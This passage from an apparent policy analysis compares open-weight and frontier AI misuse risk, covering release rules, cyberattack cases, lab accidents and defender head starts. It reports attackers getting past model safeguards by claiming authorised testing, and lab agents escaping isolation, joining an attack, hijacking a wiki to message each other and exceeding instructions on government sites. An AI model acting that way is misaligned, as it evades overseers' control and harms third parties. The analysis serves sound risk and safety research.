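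This reasoning also fits the unilateralist's curse, which is a reason for caution mainly when a developer would be the first to publish a dangerous capability, because once someone else has published it, the others can no longer prevent that mistake. DeepSeek's tiers reflect this difference by applying the extra conditions to models that would match or extend what is available. A relative rule may also be easier to keep than a pledge to pause unilaterally, because it doesn't require a company to fall behind.

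The defence is strongest for models clearly weaker than the best available one, and less convincing when a series of releases each adds a little. Suppose a committee approves any model that scores no more than five points above the strongest open-weight model. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but five such releases could raise the highest open-weight score from 60 to 85, close to the best closed model's 90. The committee would have refused the same 25-point increase in a single release.

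DeepSeek partly anticipated this problem. According to 程, its evaluators must record both a model's cumulative contribution to the risk and its marginal contribution, meaning what the release adds beyond the models and tools people already have. It is less clear how a large cumulative figure would stop a release whose marginal figure is small. The steps between releases have also been uneven. On Moonshot's test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 points better than Kimi K3, a gain any committee would notice, but nearly five points worse than V4.1-Flash. A developer that compares its model only with the strongest open-weight rival can therefore improve greatly on its own previous model and still conclude that the release adds nothing.

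Two models with similar scores can also differ in how many people can run them privately. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and the model that scores 75 is so large that only ten of them can run it privately. The other 90 would have to use a hosting company, which might notice them. If the model that scores 70 runs on a home computer, publishing it gives those 90 people a private tool for the first time. DeepSeek's rule would place that model in L1.

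Price can have a similar effect. GLM-5.2 is better at hacking than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by AISI's cost estimates an attacker could make nearly 40 long attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with GLM-5.2. The weaker model might be more useful on tasks where an attacker can fail without consequences and try again, though the stronger model would probably still be more useful on a live network, where failures set off alarms.

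According to 刘, DeepSeek recognises in its policy that risk depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which people deploy it, as well as on its ability. The red lines also depend partly on the deployment setting. But the policy requires a red-line analysis only for models in L2 and L3, so a small, cheap model slightly weaker than the strongest open-weight one can avoid the analysis most likely to reveal why it is dangerous.

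DeepSeek's red lines do not change when a rival publishes a model, but they do not limit every release, because DeepSeek checks them only after its comparison with other models has put a release in L2 or L3. If a rival has already published a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek's model could cross the same line and still be in L1. The company's general promise not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable might stop such a model, depending on how thorough the standard evaluation is.

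Fixed limits have disadvantages too. A score that indicates danger this year may mean little once defenders have fixed the flaws the test covers, and a company that is alone in respecting a limit, after ten others have crossed it, gives up a lot and prevents very little. But a developer can use a fixed limit to decide which models need a review, and leave the outcome to the reviewers. In the example, if every model that scored above 65 needed a red-line analysis, the model that scores 70 would get one whether it was assessed before or after the rival's release. After that release, the reviewers could still approve it because a stronger model was already available, but they would first have to check who can run each model and at what cost.

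## Has harm so far come through followers or through frontier models?

Closed models from frontier developers account for most of the AI-assisted hacking on public record, and the best-documented accidents happened inside frontier labs. The main exception is sexual abuse imagery, where altered open models play a large part. The record is lopsided, though, because a company can see how people use its service, but only the user sees what a private copy of a model does.

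### What did the model add?

A list of incidents shows which models attackers used, but not whether they needed them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating the marginal risk of open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would do what, and to whom.
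2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what publishing the weights adds.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research could not establish how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, compared with older technology.

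The same questions apply to closed models, but the answers depend on what each model is compared with. Suppose criminals break into 100 companies with a new model, and would have broken into 90 with a rival model or 40 without AI. The new model adds 10 break-ins if the rival is available and 60 if it isn't. Much the same is true of the rival, so each model can seem almost harmless when compared with the other, even though the two together more than double the number of break-ins.

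### Closed models in espionage and crime

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company found on its own service. The attackers, whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into several (Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025)).

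A state-backed group has its own hackers, so it could probably have attacked the same organisations without Claude, using more people or more time. It could also have tried an open-weight model, but CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking that month suggest that such a model would have been worse than Claude. Claude mostly saved the attackers labour, and nobody outside the group knows how much.

Anthropic has since described attacks it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group ran agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A lone French-speaking activist, who ran Claude on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, got into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics.

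AI seems to have made more difference to the activist than to the Russian group. Anthropic judges that a campaign like the activist's would have required many skilled people a year earlier, whereas the Russian group already had skilled people. Most of the methods were old, such as phishing and stolen passwords. But the activist exploited a WordPress flaw that nobody had documented, and a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic's statement that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique undersells operations like these.

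Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and outsiders can't check most of the details. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained about that. But some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. The security firm Gambit found that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems and turned to ChatGPT when Claude fell short (Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*).

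Anthropic is a frontier developer, but the attackers in its report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos. The company found no misuse of those two apart from one case of distillation.

### Attacks with open-weight models, and talk about them

In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had left their servers open, which let its researchers see which models they used. The groups had mostly used Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, and almost always older versions, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting. One group compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations with two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised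 security testing. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that the attacks used no new exploits. AI let the groups exploit weaknesses that the victims could have fixed, faster and in greater volume.

CrowdStrike says that the China-linked group Vapor Panda used a follower's model, DeepSeek, to target more than 200 organisations in a campaign that began on 17 October. The group reportedly combined the model with ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing. CrowdStrike reports extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. The accounts summarised in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) include no confirmation from any government or victim.

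Another attacker had already used ARTEX alongside Claude agents against South Korean banks, so attackers can apparently change models without changing much else. A gang called CyberCartel ran agents on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI against more than 400 Latin American financial targets (The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*). When attackers can substitute one model for another this easily, any single model adds little risk, whether or not its weights are public.

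Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes one case of the weakest-link pattern, in which an attacker abandoned a model that refused and finished the task with an uncensored one. More often, the attackers it studied claimed to have permission and the first model complied. An uncensored model adds little for an attacker who can persuade an ordinary one to help.

Attackers' preference for Claude also doesn't show that they needed it. The group that attacked Argentine healthcare used Opus 4.5, which GLM-5.2 at least matched in AISI's tests. So since June, anyone has been able to download a model roughly as capable as one already used to do damage.

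Attackers can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. LAMEHUG, malware associated with the Russian group Fancy Bear, sent its prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Hugging Face, according to VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*. A host can cut off that kind of access. DeepSeek can likewise cut off an attacker who uses its model through the company's own service, and the public weights make no difference to that attack.

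The evidence about GLM-5.2 is much thinner. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that within about a week of the model's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). He added that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware that researchers had found in real use weren't very good. Forum talk is also a poor guide to attacks. ChatGPT was by far the most discussed model on hacking forums in CrowdStrike's 2026 figures, but most mentions of AI models concerned outages, new versions and performance (Cyber Daily).

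GLM-5.3, which did better than earlier open-weight models in laboratory attacks, is too new for most of this evidence to cover. Z.ai published its weights on 28 August, at the end of the period covered by Anthropic's report and CrowdStrike's study of four groups, so neither can show whether attackers have adopted it since.

Criminals also sell AI services under their own brands, which can make altered models look more common than they are. The security company ThreatDown (2026) found that most of these services jailbreak a mainstream model, resell access to one, or take the money and disappear. Models that criminals trained themselves were "vanishingly rare". Anthropic and DeepSeek were among the companies unwittingly supplying this market.

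In biology, the most worrying field for misuse, the recorded cases are attempts. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons (WDBO). That shows some people are willing to try but gives no evidence on whether a closed or an open-weight model would help them more.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Altered open models have done clearer harm in the production of child sexual abuse material, which doesn't require a frontier model. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove this material from the internet, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026)). That was 14% more than in 2024, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026).

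The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the 14% rise covers images and videos together, the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to 4,600. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that the totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the rise in reports containing such material as 154%, from 193 to 491. A change in searching could not easily explain such a large rise in videos, but none of these figures measures how much material exists.

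The charity notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, and that people can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse. A finished file doesn't usually show which model made it, so the evidence for a link to open models is how people make the material, rather than a count of files made with them. The link is still strong, because fine-tuning a model on illegal photographs requires control over the model, and no reputable host would knowingly allow it.

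By Kapoor and colleagues' method, the marginal risk is high. Abuse imagery existed long before AI, but a model can produce new material without limit. The charity placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos. Existing defences also work less well against AI-generated material. Platforms find much known material by comparing files with a list of images analysts have already identified, which doesn't include newly generated ones. Analysts partly rely on visible mistakes to recognise AI-generated material, and those are becoming harder to find (Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’: AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery, report finds* (2026)).

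This is good evidence that open release can cause serious harm that developers can't reverse, but weaker evidence that the least careful follower sets the total risk. Offenders don't need a model within months of the frontier, so how far followers lag hardly matters. The harm also grows with the number of people who make and share the material, instead of depending on a single act.

### Accidents inside the labs

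OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any human attacker. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had managed to communicate with one another, and 700 of them then joined the attack. OpenAI said that no customer data was compromised (ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026)).

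On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused training, evaluation and any use of tools for its most capable models while it checked its repair of the gap (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). The pause lasted until 1 October.

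OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

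These accidents count against the view that followers are the main danger, since release rules would not have prevented them. OpenAI also lost control of its agents more than once in a few months, even though the Future of Life Institute grades it as one of the more careful developers. Nothing catastrophic followed, partly because of what the agents were trying to do, which in July was to find information that would help them do better on a test.

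But accidents also happen outside the frontier. Meta, which scored well below the three leaders on the same index, disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an outside tester misconfigured the test environment (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that open models have escaped from test environments too, and that OpenAI's agents escaped during tests in which the company had deliberately lowered their safeguards. A downloaded model whose refusals someone has removed runs in a similar state all the time, usually with nobody monitoring it. As followers' models improve, the same mistakes could do as much damage as they do at the frontier, and go unnoticed for longer.

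### Why the count favours downloads

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators identified them (Anthropic). No developer could produce such a figure for people who download a model and run it privately, because they have no accounts to ban and send the developer no data. Developers therefore have evidence about misuse of closed models that they mostly lack about private misuse of open weights.

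Suppose investigators know of n_c attacks with closed models and n_o with privately run open ones, and that they discover a fraction d_c of the first kind and d_o of the second. The true ratio of open to closed attacks is

N_o / N_c = (n_o / n_c) × (d_c / d_o)

Counts of known attacks can't settle whether attackers use closed or open models more, because nobody has measured what fraction of each kind of attack investigators discover. If investigators know of 40 closed-model attacks and 10 open-model ones, but discover 20% of closed-model attacks and only 2% of open-model ones, the real numbers are 200 and 500. With those counts, open-model attacks are more common whenever closed-model attacks are more than four times as likely to be discovered.

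| Evidence | Models involved | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic investigated its own service |
| Four hacking groups, 2026 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | The attackers left servers open |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | DeepSeek | The attackers exposed a control server |
| Abuse imagery, 2025 | Often altered open models | Analysts and the public found the files |
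| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI models | OpenAI disclosed it |

Evidence from attackers' own mistakes avoids part of the bias because it doesn't depend on a host's records. The four groups are therefore more informative than Anthropic's case studies, and these groups also used mostly Claude. But an attacker who runs a model privately may also be less likely to leave a server open. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in Cisco Talos's study used mostly closed models, but the researchers had collected prompt logs from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so they were likely to find people who use those tools.

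Accidents are also hard to detect, since the public mostly learns of them from the developer responsible. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents taking over a page on a German wiki to exchange messages (TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached outside systems. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A follower that doesn't search its logs might have had similar accidents without knowing.

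A fair comparison would have to start from the victims. Security firms could take every serious break-in they investigate over a year and try to find out whether the attackers used AI, which model they used, and whether they reached it through the developer, a reseller, another host or a private copy. Many victims' systems won't contain this information. Decoy systems that attract attackers' agents could supply some of it if researchers learned to recognise models by their behaviour. Police could also record which models they find on seized computers. This is one of the few ways to observe private use, though it covers only people who get caught.

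Companies that host open-weight models could publish how many accounts they ban and how much traffic they carry, so that researchers could compare rates of misuse instead of raw totals. Investigators would also need to ask what each attacker could have done with the next best model. For accidents, every developer could publish the number of incidents per test run, as Anthropic did. A regulator would probably have to require developers to search for incidents as well as report them, because a company that never looks can truthfully report zero.

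## Does the lag give the rest of society time to prepare?

A lag gives society warning as well as delay. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 too late for the model to appear in much of the record of harm. Its hacking ability should not have surprised anyone, because Anthropic had described the same kind of ability in Mythos Preview almost five months earlier. During a lag, software makers, hospitals and governments can see what attackers will soon be able to do, and some of them can prepare. In the earlier worked example, most of the benefit of a six-month lag came from this preparation.

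### Adapting to a capability instead of containing it

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists for long, mainly because matching any given model keeps getting cheaper. To keep terrorists from getting a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox, for example, a government would have to watch more people and machines every year. Nuclear weapons are easier to contain because they depend on enriched uranium. Even so, containing them has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

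Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and freely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what is coming and can build defences. In her plan, companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such defences could be. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal sensitive files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails and limit who can open the files (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that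 stolen files are less useful (remedy). Society would have to identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results, then start again as AI changes. Knowing about a danger isn't enough, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

AISI argues more narrowly that the lag gives "preparation time" to cyber defenders who have access to the best closed models. It describes the current window, four to seven months, as short.

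### How long is long enough?

A defence is ready in time if

L > t_notice + t_build + t_deploy

where L is the lag, t_notice is the time it takes to recognise the new capability, t_build is the time to develop a defence, and t_deploy is the time to get it to the people who need it. The table applies this to two invented cases with a lag of six months.

| | Software fix | Biological safeguard |
|---|---|---|
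| Notice the capability | 0.5 months | 1 month |
| Build the defence | 1 month | 11 months |
| Deploy it | 1.5 months | 12 months |
| Total | 3 months | 24 months |
| Result | Ready 3 months early | Ready 18 months late |

If followers' hazard were 2% a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of a catastrophe during those 18 unprotected months would be about 3%. Delay alone would close the gap only if the lag quadrupled. Defenders could also close it by starting work 18 months before the frontier reaches the capability. Good forecasting may therefore be worth more than a somewhat longer lag for slow defences, provided someone will pay for a defence against a danger that doesn't exist yet.

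Real defences also protect some people before they reach everyone, so a late one still has value. But finishing one defence within the lag is not enough when new problems keep arriving. If a new problem appears every two months and each takes the same team three months, the team falls further and further behind, even though each job fits within the lag. Toner concedes that she doesn't like society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together within a few years.

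### What defenders did with the Mythos head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software but not to the public. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, the company added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

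Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest success. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models, including Mythos Preview, and partly to the team's improved techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports.

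*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. A flaw that has been found stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

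Open-source projects, where volunteers often do the work, have fixed flaws much more slowly. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. A tally from late November covered 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of them, about one in eight (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)). Companies that own their code can move faster. Customers used Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

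The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software and only 217 fixes. It had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the preceding two months. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The ledger probably undercounts fixes, since VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Many of the findings also still need a human check. Even so, the backlog is real, and maintainers are falling behind on fixes.

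VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the count alone can't show whether the danger was exaggerated or the flaws were fixed before attackers could exploit them, as would happen if the head start had worked.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details. If he is right, defenders had less of a head start than they thought. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. AISI's tests support Anthropic's view of how large the advance in overall cyber skill is, but they don't settle how much better Mythos is at finding flaws.

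In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later, and by the end of September Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 is probably less reliable than Mythos Preview, so the head start may not be completely over. Five months was long enough for the partners that fixed their own code quickly to do a great deal, but too short for most of the volunteers.

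### When a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which starts another, much shorter race between attackers exploiting the flaw and users installing the fix. Specialists used to need weeks to turn a fix into an attack, and most users had updated by then. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020.

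*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the Firefox study mentioned earlier, tested whether an open-weight model has changed this. It simulated an unsophisticated attacker who had GLM-5.3 and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, including fixes Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours per version to produce a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer.

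It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The $1,000 doesn't include building the set-up, and the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. Similar spending on Google Chrome produced no working attack, though a better model or better instructions might have.

Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If a fix becomes public at a random moment in that cycle, it waits three and a half days on average before release, which is longer than GLM-5.3 had for any attack. That wait is still much shorter than the median of 19 days among 18 Firefox fixes from early 2026 that Xiao and colleagues studied. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to the public release sooner.

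Most software updates more slowly than a browser. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates across an organisation, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period. Some attackers are already faster than any of these schedules. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo, another tool, in under ten hours.

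The month and a half for deployment in the worked example is therefore safe only while few attackers can read fixes this quickly. A fix published in May had weeks to reach users before GLM-5.3 was available, but one published in October had perhaps a day or two. So defenders should do as much of their fixing as they can early in the lag, even if the same amount of work would cost no more later.

### How open weights help defenders

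Open-weight models help with defence too, and some defenders can't get the same help from a closed one. A hospital using an open-weight model to investigate a break-in can keep patient records and stolen files on its own machines, and it can't suddenly lose access to the model, as users of Fable 5 did in June.

Researchers outside the frontier companies can also study a downloaded model in detail, including how attackers would use it and which defences work against it. An open-source security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to track changes in persuasion and in the discovery of software flaws. He worried that restricting US models would give defenders fewer ways to anticipate attacks (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

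The number of people who can use the model also matters. The software company Graphistry said in June that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the frontier standard, according to Axios. The flaws Z.ai says it found with GLM-5.3 spanned 269 projects, and some were about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

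Unlike open release, restricted access gives defenders a period when they have the tool and most attackers don't. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, Mozilla would have had to fix its 423 bugs while attackers were looking for the same ones. But restricted access leaves out most defenders. Anthropic had about 200 partners after the June expansion, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The partners' fixes also protect many people who never use the model, since Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people, but they don't help a small company with flaws in software it wrote itself.

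Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In a cyber test of 50 tasks, its safeguards on Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for organisations vetted for defensive work, and none for organisations vetted to carry out authorised attacks. The model completed 34 of the tasks for this last group. Vetting can therefore give trusted testers the model's full ability without making it public, but the safeguards will still block many requests from defenders approved only for the lowest level.

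Defenders probably benefit most when a company gives a new model first to the maintainers of widely used software and then to a much larger vetted group, and when comparably capable open-weight models appear only after users have the important fixes. Z.ai did a short version of this when it gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to fix, so even a partner that found one on the first day would barely have finished fixing it.

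### Cyber, biology and persuasion

In cybersecurity, the model that creates the danger can also do much of the defensive work, and a finished fix can reach millions of machines at almost no cost. Bernardi and colleagues saw this as a reason to use frontier systems for defense before comparable ones spread. A lag of around six months can be enough time to secure a browser or a cloud service, but it is unlikely to be enough for a water company whose control equipment is hard to update. Lawfare is therefore right that governments need to tighten security generally instead of relying on guardrails and export bans.

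Defences against biological threats are mostly physical. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. AI can help design a vaccine, but people still have to test it, make it and give it to patients. Screening could start sooner because only a limited number of suppliers would have to do it, though buyers could avoid it by using any supplier that doesn't screen. None of these measures depends on knowing exactly which model will be dangerous, so governments can begin well before frontier models become dangerous.

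The rest of society may already be late in preparing. Toner thought in 2025 that the time to prepare for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. By August of that year, the altered version of OpenAI's open-weight model scored about as well as o3 on outside biology tests. If o3 was close to the danger OpenAI described, the time to prepare lasted only months. Tests like these can't show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory, so there may be more time than that.

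By 2024, the lag left society little time to prepare for AI persuasion. Bernardi and colleagues noted that year that tools for making convincing text, images and audio were already widely available, and that frontier language models were about as persuasive as people. A much more persuasive model would give defenders new time to prepare, but they might not notice the change for a long time, since it is hard to trace a voter's changed opinion to AI-generated text.

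The available defences work slowly and only in part. Governments can criminalise election interference, websites can check that accounts belong to real people, and news organisations can attach records of where a picture came from. Public warnings have a drawback, because once voters expect fakes everywhere, a politician caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. As a last resort, a country can rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons. The harm from persuasion grows with the number of people it reaches, so even a defence that arrives late or covers only some websites prevents part of it. A vaccine that arrives after an outbreak has spread also helps, but by then a single careless release may already have killed many people.

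## What does caution at the frontier achieve if followers catch up?

A slower frontier gives defenders more time only if followers slow down as well, and many people doubt that they would. Suppose a frontier developer declines to build a system it considers too dangerous, and a less careful company builds it six months later with weaker safeguards, and perhaps releases it for anyone to download. The first developer's restraint has delayed the danger by six months. In that time the developer has lost customers, staff and influence over the rest of the industry, and the less careful company may have taken the lead.

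Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a version of this argument to Hall. Once capable models are freely available, he said, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is, and how long it lasts. If rivals can copy any advance within months, a careful developer that falls behind can copy too, so it won't necessarily lose the lead for good. Falling behind would matter much more if the new leader's models could speed up its research enough for it to pull away.

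Delay can be valuable even if followers catch up, because it gives others time to act, as when software makers fixed a great many flaws during their head start with Mythos Preview. The argument that caution is futile also has little force against precautions that barely slow development. Better supervision of internal agents, for example, prevents accidents at the frontier whatever followers do later. The argument applies mainly to slowing down and withholding capabilities, and its strength there depends largely on whether followers would catch up on the same date whether or not the leader held back.

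### A model of catching up

Let G be the gap between leader and follower, in months of frontier progress at the original pace. The leader advances at pace f. The follower's own research, chips and data move it forward at pace h, and it gains a further kG by learning from the leader, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Each month the gap changes by

f − (h + kG)

If f = 1, h = 0.5 and k = 0.125 a month, a follower four months behind gains half a month of progress each month from its own work and another half (0.125 × 4) from transfer. It keeps pace with the leader, so the gap stays at four months. A gap of any other size moves towards four months, closing half the remaining difference about every five and a half months. In general, the gap settles at (f − h) / k. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

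| Case | f | h | k | Gap settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 months |
| Leader slows by a quarter | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 months |
| Transfer halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 8 months |
| Both changes | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 4 months |
| Follower's own pace cut by a fifth | 1 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 4.8 months |

If the leader slows by a quarter, its lead halves. The follower slows too, because it has less to copy, and in the long run it also advances at the leader's reduced pace of 0.75. The slowdown sets the leader back three months after one year and six months after two. It sets the follower back about 1.4 months after one year and 4.1 months after two. So restraint does delay the follower, but only gradually and by less than it delays the leader.

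Each capability then appears later but spreads sooner afterwards. At the slower pace, the leader takes 2.7 calendar months to make two months' worth of progress, so the lag falls from four months to 2.7. A government stockpiling protective equipment can use the whole delay, but a team that can't start work until it has the new model has less time before the capability spreads.

Halving the transfer from leader to follower widens the gap from four months to about six after a year, and eventually to eight. After that one-time delay of four months, the follower advances as fast as the leader again. A leader that halves the transfer can instead work a quarter more slowly and keep its four-month lead.

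The follower overtakes if its own pace h exceeds f. If the leader slows to 0.4 while h is 0.5, a four-month lead disappears in about 14 months. The formula then no longer applies, because the former leader can now copy the follower, and the frontier advances at the follower's pace of 0.5. A leader acting alone can therefore slow the frontier only to h. To slow it further, the follower would have to agree, or h would have to be reduced some other way.

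### The same gap can hide very different followers

Measurements of the present lag can't show how much a leader could slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed. The answer matters a great deal to their plan because they want American companies to slow down even if no agreement with China is possible.

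The catch-up model supports them. All three followers in this table are four months behind today.

| Follower's own pace (h) | Transfer (k) | Result if the leader slows to 0.75 | Time to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.025 | Follower overtakes after 20 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | Gap settles at 2 months | 5.5 months |
| 0.1 | 0.225 | Gap settles at 2.9 months | 10.2 months |

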